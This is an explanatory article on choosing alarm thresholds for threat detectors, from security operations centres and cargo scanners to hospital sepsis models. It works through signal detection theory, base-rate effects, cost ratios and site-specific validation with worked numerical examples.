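# Setting alarm thresholds for automated threat warning systems that people must act on

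## What a threat warning system does and where the evidence comes from

A threat warning system monitors a stream of events and alerts a person to those that look dangerous. Airports use such systems to screen cargo, hospitals to monitor patients' hearts, refineries to track pressures and levels, and companies to detect intruders on their computer networks. The automated part, the *detector*, gives each event a score for how threatening it looks. When the score reaches a preset *threshold*, the system raises an *alarm*, a signal that a person should check something or act. That person is the *operator*, who may be a nurse, a control-room worker, a security analyst or a police officer. Whoever chooses the threshold faces a trade-off, because lowering it catches more threats but also sends the operator more harmless events.

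### One alarm from start to finish

At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, through a badly configured database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to it, at least one of them malicious, then used the server to scan 250 outside computers and make 1,069 login attempts. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the sequence in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* from the incident report and alarm log of the centre's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks and responds to attacks.

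The connection, the download and the scans are the events. The SOC's detector compares network logs with written rules, so its score has only two values, match or no match. The threshold is part of the rule. For example, anyone who writes a rule against scanning has to decide how many machines a computer may contact before it counts as scanning. A machine-learning detector instead produces a graded score, such as 0.83, and staff can change the threshold without changing the model.

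The break-in then set off about 1,100 alarms, nearly all for what the server did once the attacker controlled it. Analysts checked, opened a ticket and confirmed that a download was malicious. They blocked traffic to and from the server and suspended related machines. In late December they restored an image of the server for forensic study. The SOC's written report on the attack later made it possible to confirm that those alarms pointed to a real threat, and without such records nobody can tell whether a threshold is set correctly.

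A warning system can also fail after the detector has worked. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target, a newly installed detector found the malware and raised an alarm. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that Target's security operations center in Bangalore passed the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Researchers call acting on an alarm *compliance*, which was missing at Target. They call taking the system's silence as a sign that all is well *reliance*, as when cargo handlers load every box that raised no alarm.

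### Counting the outcomes

Each event has one of four outcomes. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) illustrates them with an imaginary explosives scanner that checks 10,100 items of air cargo, 100 of which contain a bomb.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 500 false alarms | 9,500 correct silences | 10,000 |
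| Total | 590 | 9,510 | 10,100 |

The *hit rate* is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that raise one, here 500 of 10,000, or 5%. *Precision*, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of alarms that are real threats, here 90 of 590, or about 15%. The *base rate* is the share of real threats among everything the detector scores, here about 1%.

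Cazares, writing for managers who buy equipment for the US defence and homeland security departments, used the table to explain why developers and operators disagree about the same scanner at the same threshold. Developers test it on known threats and known harmless items, and are pleased that it detects 90% of the threats and raises false alarms on 5% of the harmless items. Operators see only the 590 alarms, and find that 85% of them are false.

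Moving the threshold changes all of these figures except the base rate. Choosing a new threshold is easier when the detector gives a *calibrated score*, which can be read as a probability. If the score is calibrated, about one in ten events scored 10% is a real threat. Staff can then weigh the consequences of a miss directly against those of a false alarm. An uncalibrated score of 0.83 only ranks an event above one scored 0.7.

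Some fields use "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm (5% in the cargo example), and others use it for the share of alarms that are false (85%). *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports a "false positive rate" of 88.8% for hospital heart monitors, meaning that 88.8% of the alarms examined were false. The typical figure of "above 90%" for network intrusion detectors in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) has the same meaning, since a detector that flagged nine of every ten harmless events would be impractical. Weather forecasters use separate names for the two measures. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* uses "ratio" for the share of alarms that are false and "rate" for the share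 of non-events that raise an alarm. From here on, *false alarm rate* means the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, and the other measure is called the share of alarms that are false.

Cazares adds a further usage, the number of false alarms per hour or per kilometre, and notes that defence documents sometimes mix up all of these usages. The count per hour is useful because a vehicle searching a road for buried bombs does not meet a fixed set of items, so nobody can say how many times it correctly gave no alarm. Dividing the road into one-metre sections instead of ten-metre sections lowers the false alarm rate, though the detector has not changed. Network traffic has the same problem, since one attack may be a single connection or thousands of packets.

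A true alarm can still be useless. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 SOC staff, who distinguished false alarms from *benign triggers*, alarms that correctly match their rule but have a harmless explanation at that site. For instance, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the company knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. Hospitals have a related category, the *non-actionable alarm*, which calls for no response whether it is true or false. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each attack by itself. Only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines advise treatment.

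How people classify alarms can greatly change how accurate a detector appears. Of the 115 million alarms that Yang and colleagues studied, about 0.01% came from successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. About one alarm in ten thousand was correct if only successful attacks count as threats, but more than a quarter were correct if failed attempts also count.

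*Alarm load* is the number of alarms one operator receives in a given time. *Alarm fatigue* is the slower, weaker or absent response that follows exposure to many alarms that needed no action. *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* (Jacques and Williams, 2016) describes it in hospital staff as desensitisation that leads them to respond late or miss an important alarm.

### Three fields with a long record

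Hospitals have the best counts of alarms. A bedside monitor in intensive care tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen, and the threat is a dangerous change in the patient's body. The threshold can be as simple as a heart rate below 50 or above 130. A nurse responds, and must do so at once when the monitor signals a stopped heart, which it does after five or six seconds without a beat. Drew and colleagues stored every alarm from 77 beds at the University of California, San Francisco, through March 2013. There were more than 2.5 million, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the stored waveforms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with a weak heart signal produced 45% of those alarms, so the exact percentage depends heavily on a single patient. Hospitals also run prediction models, which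 use a patient's records to estimate the risk of a complication such as sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. These models are meant to warn hours ahead, which gives a doctor or nurse time to order tests.

In refineries, chemical works, power stations and pipelines, the threat is a pressure, temperature or level drifting out of its safe range, and the control-room operator usually has minutes to respond. Engineers set the alarm some way short of the point at which automatic protection shuts the plant down. *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by the engineering company ABB, treats the gap between the two as the operator's time to respond. Under the international standard IEC 62682, a condition must need "a timely response" to qualify for an alarm, so a message that a pump has stopped in normal operation does not qualify. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety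 Executive (HSE), also says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Where a company counts an alarm among its protections against a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the operator's response as part of the safety system, alongside the sensor and the valve.

The industry learned much of this from accidents. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, reports that one problem at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was that alarms came faster than operators could respond. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Later US federal rules, in eCFR's *Control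 room management*, require pipeline companies to identify every month the safety-related points that gave false alarms, and to check at least once a year that controllers have time to analyse alarms and react. Accident inquiries and engineering practice provide strong evidence of what goes wrong in an emergency, but much less evidence of how often a given threshold catches a real fault.

In cybersecurity the threat is a person trying to get into a system or already inside it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the tiers in which SOC analysts usually work. The first does the initial review, the second investigates and escalates, and the third hunts for intruders and does forensic work. Timescales vary more than in a hospital or a plant. At the Illinois centre, staff detected 66% of successful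 attacks on the same day, but investigations took 53 days on average. The SOC's nine members faced between 24,000 and 134,000 network alarms a day, although an automatic system has handled some of them since 2020. Yang and colleagues warn that their data come from one research centre with a deliberately open network, and SOCs rarely release their logs, so there is little to compare the data with.

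### How security work differs

Findings about human attention from research on nurses and control-room staff probably also apply to police control rooms and airport screening lines, but the numbers from that research mostly do not.

One reason is that the threats are rare. In the San Francisco study, 17 of 461 patients suffered a cardiac or respiratory arrest within the month. The Illinois SOC recorded 11 successful attacks in four years. Bombs in air cargo are far rarer than either, and Cazares points out that even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms when threats are this rare. If one item in a million held a bomb, the scanner in the table would raise about 55,000 false alarms for every hit. Rare threats also give operators little practice. An intensive-care nurse sees real emergencies often enough to learn what they look like, while a cargo screener may never see one.

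Security threats also come from people who adapt. An attacker can probe a detector, learn what it ignores and stay below its threshold, whereas a failing heart or a leaking valve behaves the same way wherever the threshold is set. Cybersecurity shares this problem, which makes it the closest of the three fields. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alarm or skim by severity label, and that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. A hit rate measured on last year's attacks may therefore overstate how well a detector will catch this year's.

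Some misses are never discovered. When a monitor misses a cardiac arrest or a plant alarm misses an overfilling vessel, the consequences usually show before long, but a weapon that passes a checkpoint may leave no trace. In the cargo example, staff open the 590 items that raised an alarm and load the other 9,510 unexamined, so in daily use they can measure precision but not the hit rate. Even a careful SOC cannot count all its misses. Network alarms could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks at the Illinois centre, and the 11 include only those that somebody eventually found.

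Finally, a false alarm in security work can harm a person who has done nothing wrong. At the bedside, a false alarm means a short walk for a nurse and perhaps some lost sleep for a patient. In a plant, it distracts operators or, at worst, causes a needless shutdown. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most SOCs avoid letting a detector act by itself, for fear of disrupting the business. A police alarm about a person can lead to a search, an arrest or the arrival of armed officers who expect a gun. A low threshold that is sensible when a nurse can check the alarm with a glance may be indefensible for police alarms, unless someone can check them in a harmless way first.

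## Choosing an alarm threshold when threats are rare

Signal detection theory is the standard way to set an alarm threshold when threats and harmless events can look alike. It separates how well a detector can tell the two apart, which is a matter of engineering, from how much evidence should trigger an alarm, which depends on how rare threats are and how much harm missed threats and false alarms do. The theory began with radar in the Second World War, and psychologists, doctors and weather forecasters now use it too. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022), a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, applies it to airline passengers.

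### Two overlapping distributions

On a computer network, most harmless events score low, but an engineer who logs in at three in the morning may score high. Most attacks score high, but a patient attacker may score low. A graph of the scores has one hump for harmless events and one for attacks, and where the humps overlap, no threshold can separate an attack from a harmless event. The distance between the averages of the two humps, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), is called *d′* ("d-prime"). When d′ is 0, the humps coincide and the score cannot distinguish attacks from harmless events.

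Suppose an electricity grid operator has a detector that scores 100,000 events a day on its control network. One real attack event occurs every ten days on average, so the base rate is one in a million. Scores for harmless events follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for attack events have the same shape and spread but an average of 4, so d′ is 4.

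Few real detectors are this good. Scurich and colleagues reproduce a 2002 list of d′ values for diagnostic tests, in which tornado forecasts score 1.0, algorithmic screening for cervical cancer 1.8 and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer 2.0. They add that values of 3 or more are rare. Even with its excellent detector, the grid company faces an unattractive set of choices:

| Threshold | Alarms a day | Hit rate | Attacks missed a year | Alarms for each attack caught |
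|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | 98% | 1 | 23,000 |
| 2.5 | 621 | 93% | 2 | 6,700 |
| 3 | 135 | 84% | 6 | 1,600 |
| 3.5 | 23 | 69% | 11 | 340 |
| 4 | 3 | 50% | 18 | 64 |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks, but each additional attack caught comes with more extra alarms than the last. Lowering it from 4 to 3.5 adds about 1,000 alarms for each extra attack caught, and lowering it from 2.5 to 2 adds about 375,000.

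The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the lower left, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm, to the upper right, where everything does. Changing the threshold moves the company to a different point on the same curve, and only a better detector raises the curve itself. With a d′ of 5, a threshold of 3 would still bring 135 alarms a day but would catch 98% of attacks instead of 84%.

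Developers often quote the area under this curve. Landy proves in the tutorial *Signal Detection Theory* that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. The area for the grid company's detector is 99.8%, but at a threshold of 2 the staff would still check 23,000 alarms for every attack.

### Why most alarms are false

The figure of 23,000 comes from simple counting. Call the base rate b, the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f. Among N events there are bN threats, and hbN of them raise an alarm. The other (1 − b)N events are harmless, and f(1 − b)N of them raise one too. Precision follows from these counts:

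precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given a threat into the chance of a threat given an alarm. When threats are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision is high only if the false alarm rate is small compared with the base rate. At a threshold of 3, the grid company's false alarm rate is 0.135%, which is 1,350 times the base rate.

People tend to ignore the base rate when they estimate how likely a positive result is to be correct, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

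Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each touches ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. At a more realistic hit rate of 70%, 58% are real. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, even with a perfect hit rate. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's ability to suppress false alarms is what limits its performance.

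Few detectors of the time met that requirement. Axelsson compared it with others' published test results and found that several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Some came close, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, but hit rates in that evaluation fell sharply when the attacks were new. Two decades later Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found most published false alarm rates still near 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, calculated that on a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of data packets would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. Some 37,000 analysts would be needed on shift to check them.

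Erbacher scored single packets, and concedes that the problem is milder for whole sessions because there are far fewer of them. Many attacks also leave more than one trace, as the Illinois break-in did. If an attack on the grid company produced ten events instead of one, each with an independent 50% chance of scoring above 4, the company would have a 99.9% chance of at least one alarm at a load of three alarms a day. Real traces are seldom independent, since an attacker who evades a rule once can evade it ten times. Still, a site whose attackers leave many traces can set a higher threshold than the single-event arithmetic suggests.

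*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) cites an estimate that a luggage scanner with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would raise 5 million false alarms for each true alarm. This implies a base rate of about one bomb per 95 million bags.

When attacks are rare, almost all events that raise no alarm are harmless, even if the detector is poor. At a threshold of 4, the grid company misses half of all attacks, yet only one in two million events that raise no alarm is an attack. With no detector at all, the figure would be one in a million, so an operator could mistake the low rate for proof of a good detector.

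### Pricing a miss against a false alarm

To choose among the thresholds in the table, the company has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Write C_miss and C_false for the two costs, and take an event that has probability p of being a real threat. If the system raises no alarm, the average loss is p × C_miss. If it raises one, the average loss is (1 − p) × C_false. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_false is smaller than p × C_miss, which rearranges to

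p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should sound an alarm for any event with more than a 1% chance of being a real threat. If its score is a calibrated probability, the threshold is 1%, with no separate adjustment for the base rate because the score already includes it.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse a given threshold treats a missed threat than a false alarm. Swets and colleagues discuss a radiologist who might order further tests at a 5% chance of breast cancer, or at 2%. By the rule, the 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2% threshold as 49 times as bad. In their illustration, the lower threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and gives false alarms for 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

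A detector that gives raw scores needs one more step. The *likelihood ratio* of a score is the height of the threat hump at that score divided by the height of the harmless hump, or how many times more typical the score is of threats than of harmless events. Combining Bayes' rule with the cost rule gives an equivalent instruction, which is to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio is at least β, where

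β = (number of harmless events per threat) × (C_false / C_miss)

So β is the strength of evidence that an event must show before it is worth an alarm. It is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold. Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who published it in 1954. When both humps are normal with the same spread and harmless scores average 0, the likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Landy sets this equal to β and takes logarithms to find the threshold:

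threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the humps, where the threshold belongs if β is 1. Rarer threats raise β and therefore the threshold, while more harmful misses lower both. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face both conditions, since bombs are extremely rare and missing one is a disaster.

The grid company has a million harmless events for every attack. If it judges one miss to be as bad as a million false alarms, β is 1, its natural logarithm is 0, and the threshold is 4/2 = 2. If it judges one miss to be as bad as ten thousand false alarms, β is 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and the threshold is 2 + 4.6/4, or about 3.15.

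| Price of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best threshold | Alarms a day | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.73 | 10 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.15 | 81 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2.58 | 500 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 | 2,275 | 98% |

Small errors around the best threshold do little harm. If a missed attack is ten thousand times as bad as a wasted check, the best threshold is 3.15. A threshold of 3 costs the company only 5% more, but a threshold of 2 costs about eight times as much. Managers may also be surprised by the ratio their threshold implies. A manager who sets it at 4, to get three alarms a day, is acting as if a missed attack on the grid were only 335 times as bad as a wasted check.

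Minimising the number of mistakes is a poor goal here because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. It would set the threshold at 5.45, which would produce about one false alarm a year and detect 7% of threats. A system that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9999% of events. Similarly, Erbacher rejects accuracy as a measure of intrusion detectors because correctly ignoring harmless packets has no value and there are vast numbers of them.

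If the detector is weaker, with a d′ of 2, and a miss is as bad as ten thousand false alarms, the best threshold is 3.3, which catches only 10% of attacks. The company would avoid about 5% of the losses it would have with no detector, compared with 72% at a d′ of 4. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, state that, in general, the harder it is to tell threats from harmless events, the further the best threshold lies from the midpoint. They compare this to people slowing down in a cluttered room when it is dark, although the obstacles are no more numerous or painful than before.

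People who set thresholds by feel tend to adjust them too little. In the laboratory experiments that Landy reviews, participants move their threshold in the right direction when signals are rare or payoffs are lopsided, but by less than the formula recommends. Lynn and Barrett add that people adjust to base rates more readily than to costs. Both findings favour writing down the base rate and the costs and calculating the threshold from them.

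### Can anyone state the costs?

The rule needs only a ratio, how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, which is easier to state than how bad either one is alone. Even so, Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, reports that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their choices, or unaware of it. When nobody sets a ratio, each person applies their own. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which more than 250 technicians at 17 bases inspected the same 149 metal specimens for cracks. The technicians' false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

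The difficulty for the grid company is estimating the cost of a miss. A rough estimate starts with Erbacher's figure of $3.92 million for the average successful cyberattack. If an analyst costs $60 an hour and checks 12 alarms an hour, a false alarm costs $5, and a miss costs as much as 784,000 false alarms. The best threshold is then 2.06, which produces about 2,000 alarms a day. But not every missed attack will succeed. If one in ten would, a miss costs as much as 78,400 false alarms, the threshold rises to 2.64, and the number of alarms drops to about 420 a day. C_miss is the difference between the outcomes with and without an alarm, so it is smaller still if the operator could not have stopped the attack anyway.

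Average losses are also a poor guide to the attack that a grid company fears most. A company that has never suffered a long regional blackout has no record from which to estimate the loss, which would include deaths. Assigning a very large value to that loss produces too many alarms. Each tenfold increase lowers the threshold by about 0.58, and if one missed attack counts as much as 100 million false alarms, the company would face nearly 20,000 alarms a day. Swets and colleagues note a similar problem in inspecting aircraft wings, where weighing lives against dollars favours a low threshold, but cracks are so rare that even a moderate or strict one tends to produce an unworkable number of false alarms. The rule also minimises the average loss over many decisions, so a company that a single blackout would ruin has reason to set a more cautious threshold than the rule gives, or to spend the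 money on limiting the damage instead.

The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate, especially when the people who set the threshold don't have to deal with them. Swets and colleagues say that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specify a high hit rate and do not mention false alarms. The US aviation regulator once ordered airlines to shut down their collision warnings because the warnings distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Hospital monitors are also set to miss as little as possible. According to the medical teaching site OpenAnesthesia, one study of heart operations found 1.2 alarms a minute, 80% of which had no effect on treatment.

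False alarms can also harm bystanders. Swets and colleagues report an estimate that, in routine HIV screening of a company's employees, six of every seven people who tested positive on both a first and a confirmatory test did not have the virus. On the grid, a false alarm can cause a power cut. Suppose one false alarm in a thousand leads staff to disconnect a substation needlessly, costing the homes and businesses it serves $50,000. The average false alarm then costs $55 instead of $5, and the best threshold rises by 0.6.

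Adding harms up like this assumes that preventing enough attacks can justify a wrongful arrest, and many people would reject that. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable balance "an inherently subjective value judgment" and warn that the balance implicit in current aviation screening may not be acceptable to everyone it affects. One alternative is to cap the false alarm rate and accept whatever hit rate results. A cap makes the limit on harm explicit, but it still implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the grid company allows itself 100 false alarms a day, its threshold is 3.09, and it treats a miss as about 13,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

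### Unknown base rates and tired operators

The base rate is often as uncertain as the costs, and a tenfold error in either moves the threshold by the same amount. If one miss is as bad as ten thousand false alarms, the grid company should accept about 500 alarms a day if attacks come daily, and about 10 a day if they come every hundred days. Recent experience may not show which rate is right. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, studied 24.5 million alarms that a security operations centre collected from an educational institution's network over about five weeks. None of them came from a security incident, so the researchers had to replay ten successful attacks, which added 616 alarms. Five weeks without an incident is weak evidence of safety, because if attacks came at random, once every twelve days on average, about one five-week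 period in twenty would still pass without any.

Base rates also differ between places, so a threshold that suits one site may be badly wrong at another. Swets and colleagues calculate that the best β for HIV tests would range from almost 1 to 3,000 because base rates differ between the groups tested.

In security, the threshold can change how often attackers try and what they try. Scurich and colleagues learned that the US Transportation Security Administration picks passengers for quicker screening at random, with better odds for those who look less risky, instead of using a fixed threshold. This keeps attackers from counting on the quick lane, but any randomness adds errors. With a d′ of 2, half the passengers low-risk and both kinds of error weighted equally, a moderate amount of randomness nearly doubled the expected loss from errors, from 0.16 to 0.30 per passenger on a scale where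 one error counts as 1. They did not estimate how many attacks randomness deters, which the agency would need to know to judge whether deterrence justifies the extra errors.

The cost rule also assumes that the operator handles each alarm equally well, however many there are. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the alarm and the person who watches it as one system. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, they found that the two together may do better than the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. As a made-up example, suppose the grid company's staff acted on 90% of real alarms at a threshold of 3, with 135 alarms a day, but on only half at a threshold of 2, with 2,275 a day. They would then stop 76% of attacks at the higher threshold and only 49% at the lower one. Yet the cost rule would give a threshold of 2 if a miss were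 judged as bad as a million false alarms. A company can correct for this by replacing the hit rate with the share of attacks that staff actually stop, if it has measured that share at several alarm loads, and by counting how many alarms its staff have time to check.

Finally, the formula with d′ assumes that scores follow two normal curves of equal spread. Comparing the likelihood ratio with β does not depend on that assumption, but every alarm count in the tables does, because nearly all alarms come from the extreme tail of the harmless scores when threats are rare. If the standard deviation of those scores were 1.2 instead of 1, a threshold of 3 would produce 621 alarms a day instead of 135.

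## Testing the detector at the site where it will be used

The grid company's alarm counts depend on an assumed distribution of scores, and it can learn the real distribution only by running the detector on its own network. A vendor's test or another company's results can mislead badly, even when the software is identical. The best evidence of this comes from hospitals, several of which have measured the same warning model on their own patients.

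### Checking whether a score is a probability

The cost rule can be applied directly to a calibrated score, and staff can check calibration with a *calibration plot*. They group past events into bands by score, such as those near 5% and those near 10%, and plot the share of real threats in each band against the band's average score. If the score is calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high. Suppose a company judges a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm and therefore sets its threshold at 10%. If only 40 of every 1,000 events scored 10% are real threats, staff are checking events with a 4% chance of being real, which is too low to justify an alarm by the company's own judgment.

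A score that is calibrated at one site can be wrong at another simply because threats are more common there. If threats look the same at both sites and only the base rate differs, staff can correct the score by working in odds (the chance of a threat divided by the chance of no threat):

odds at new site = odds at old site × (base-rate odds at new site / base-rate odds at old site)

At a hospital where 2.2% of patients develop sepsis, a calibrated score of 10% means a patient has a 10% risk. At a hospital where 7.1% develop it, the same readings imply a risk of 27%. Adjusting the score for the difference in sepsis rates leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it cannot fix a detector that ranks them badly. The adjustment also fails if the patients differ in other ways, as they do in practice.

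### One sepsis model in four health systems

Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each health system chooses its own threshold. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model to their own past patients. Sepsis developed in 7,401 of these stays and visits, or 3.3%. For each health system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the cases.

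| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a 60% hit rate | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Precision per prediction, next four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
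| Scores over the threshold for each correct one, next four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would catch more than 60% with Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would raise more alarms than it does now. The scores were not interchangeable even after local tuning. The researchers point to differences between patients: the model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at Michigan and Oregon, which treat more complex cases and keep patients longer.

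MetroHealth had the highest area under the ROC curve, yet its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The 60% hit rate also overstates the model's performance. The model is unreliable in the first hour until a blood count comes back, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers Michigan's hit rate to 42%.

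Precision per stay is the share of patients who developed sepsis among those whose score ever crossed the threshold, but a nurse looking at an alarm wants to know whether this patient is about to develop sepsis. When a score counted as correct only if sepsis developed within four hours, 2 to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct, and the hit rate fell to between 25% and 44%. With a twelve-hour window, there were 21 to 35 scores above the threshold for each correct one. Many were repeats, since a patient who stays above the threshold for two hours produces eight. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing each patient's alarms for eight hours after the first. This cut the number of alarms substantially, but precision stayed low. At every site, alarms were concentrated just after admission.

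### Scoring the patient or scoring the moment

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much the counting method matters. They used 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where the untuned version of the same model ran without showing its scores to clinicians. They set the threshold at 25, Epic's suggested starting point.

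The first method gave each patient one score. For patients who developed sepsis, it was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The area under the ROC curve was 0.86 and precision was 14.5%. Starting two hours after admission, the second method took the highest score of the past two hours every hour and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The area under the curve fell to 0.62 and precision to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

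The first method makes the detector look better because it uses the time of sepsis onset to choose which score to count, so a false alarm three days before onset is left out. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alarm, since half went home within 4.7 hours, while the median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days. Wong and colleagues also found lower areas under the curve when they scored each prediction, but the drop was smaller, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.86 at four hours.

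When Tuttle and colleagues silenced alarms for eight hours after each one, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. Part of that drop probably comes from the scoring rule. An alarm nine hours before sepsis counts as false, even though a doctor might find it useful, and it then silences most of the period in which an alarm would count as correct.

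The same choice arises in network security. A vendor can report the share of compromised accounts that its detector flagged at least once in a month, while analysts review its alarms one login at a time.

### Hits within an alarm budget

A more realistic test replays past records as if the detector had been live. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, did this for P-WIN, a model that predicts emergencies such as resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. They trained it on admissions from 2014 to 2020 and replayed those from 2021 and 2022, which covered 60,251 patient-days and 504 emergencies. In one version, they computed a score every hour, counted an alarm when it passed the threshold, and ignored that child's scores for 12 hours after each alarm. They counted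 an emergency as caught if there was an alarm in the 24 hours before it. They repeated this at many thresholds and plotted alarms per patient-day against the share of emergencies caught.

The unit already had a rule-based warning tool, which raised 0.10 alarms per patient-day and caught 38% of emergencies. P-WIN caught the same share with 0.03 alarms per patient-day and 66% with 0.10. Catching 80% took about 0.20, or about ten alarms per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit, and the median warning came ten hours before the emergency. Raising the share caught from 66% to 80% would have caught about 70 more emergencies over the two years and added about 6,000 alarms, or about 85 for each extra emergency.

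The 66% is P-WIN's *hit rate within an alarm budget*, meaning the hit rate at the lowest threshold that keeps the alarm load within what the operators can handle. If a site scores N events a day and its staff can check K alarms, the threshold t has to satisfy

N × (b × h(t) + (1 − b) × f(t)) = K

where b is the base rate and h(t) and f(t) are the hit rate and false alarm rate at that threshold. The measure is h(t). It lets a buyer compare two detectors at the same workload.

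The conventional test of P-WIN made the workload look much lighter than the replay did. The test used one random moment from each uneventful admission. At an 80% hit rate and a two-hour horizon, P-WIN raised 1.6 alarms for each correct one. In the replay, the figure was 9.3 when counted by admission. Dividing all the alarms in the replay by the emergencies caught gives about 30.

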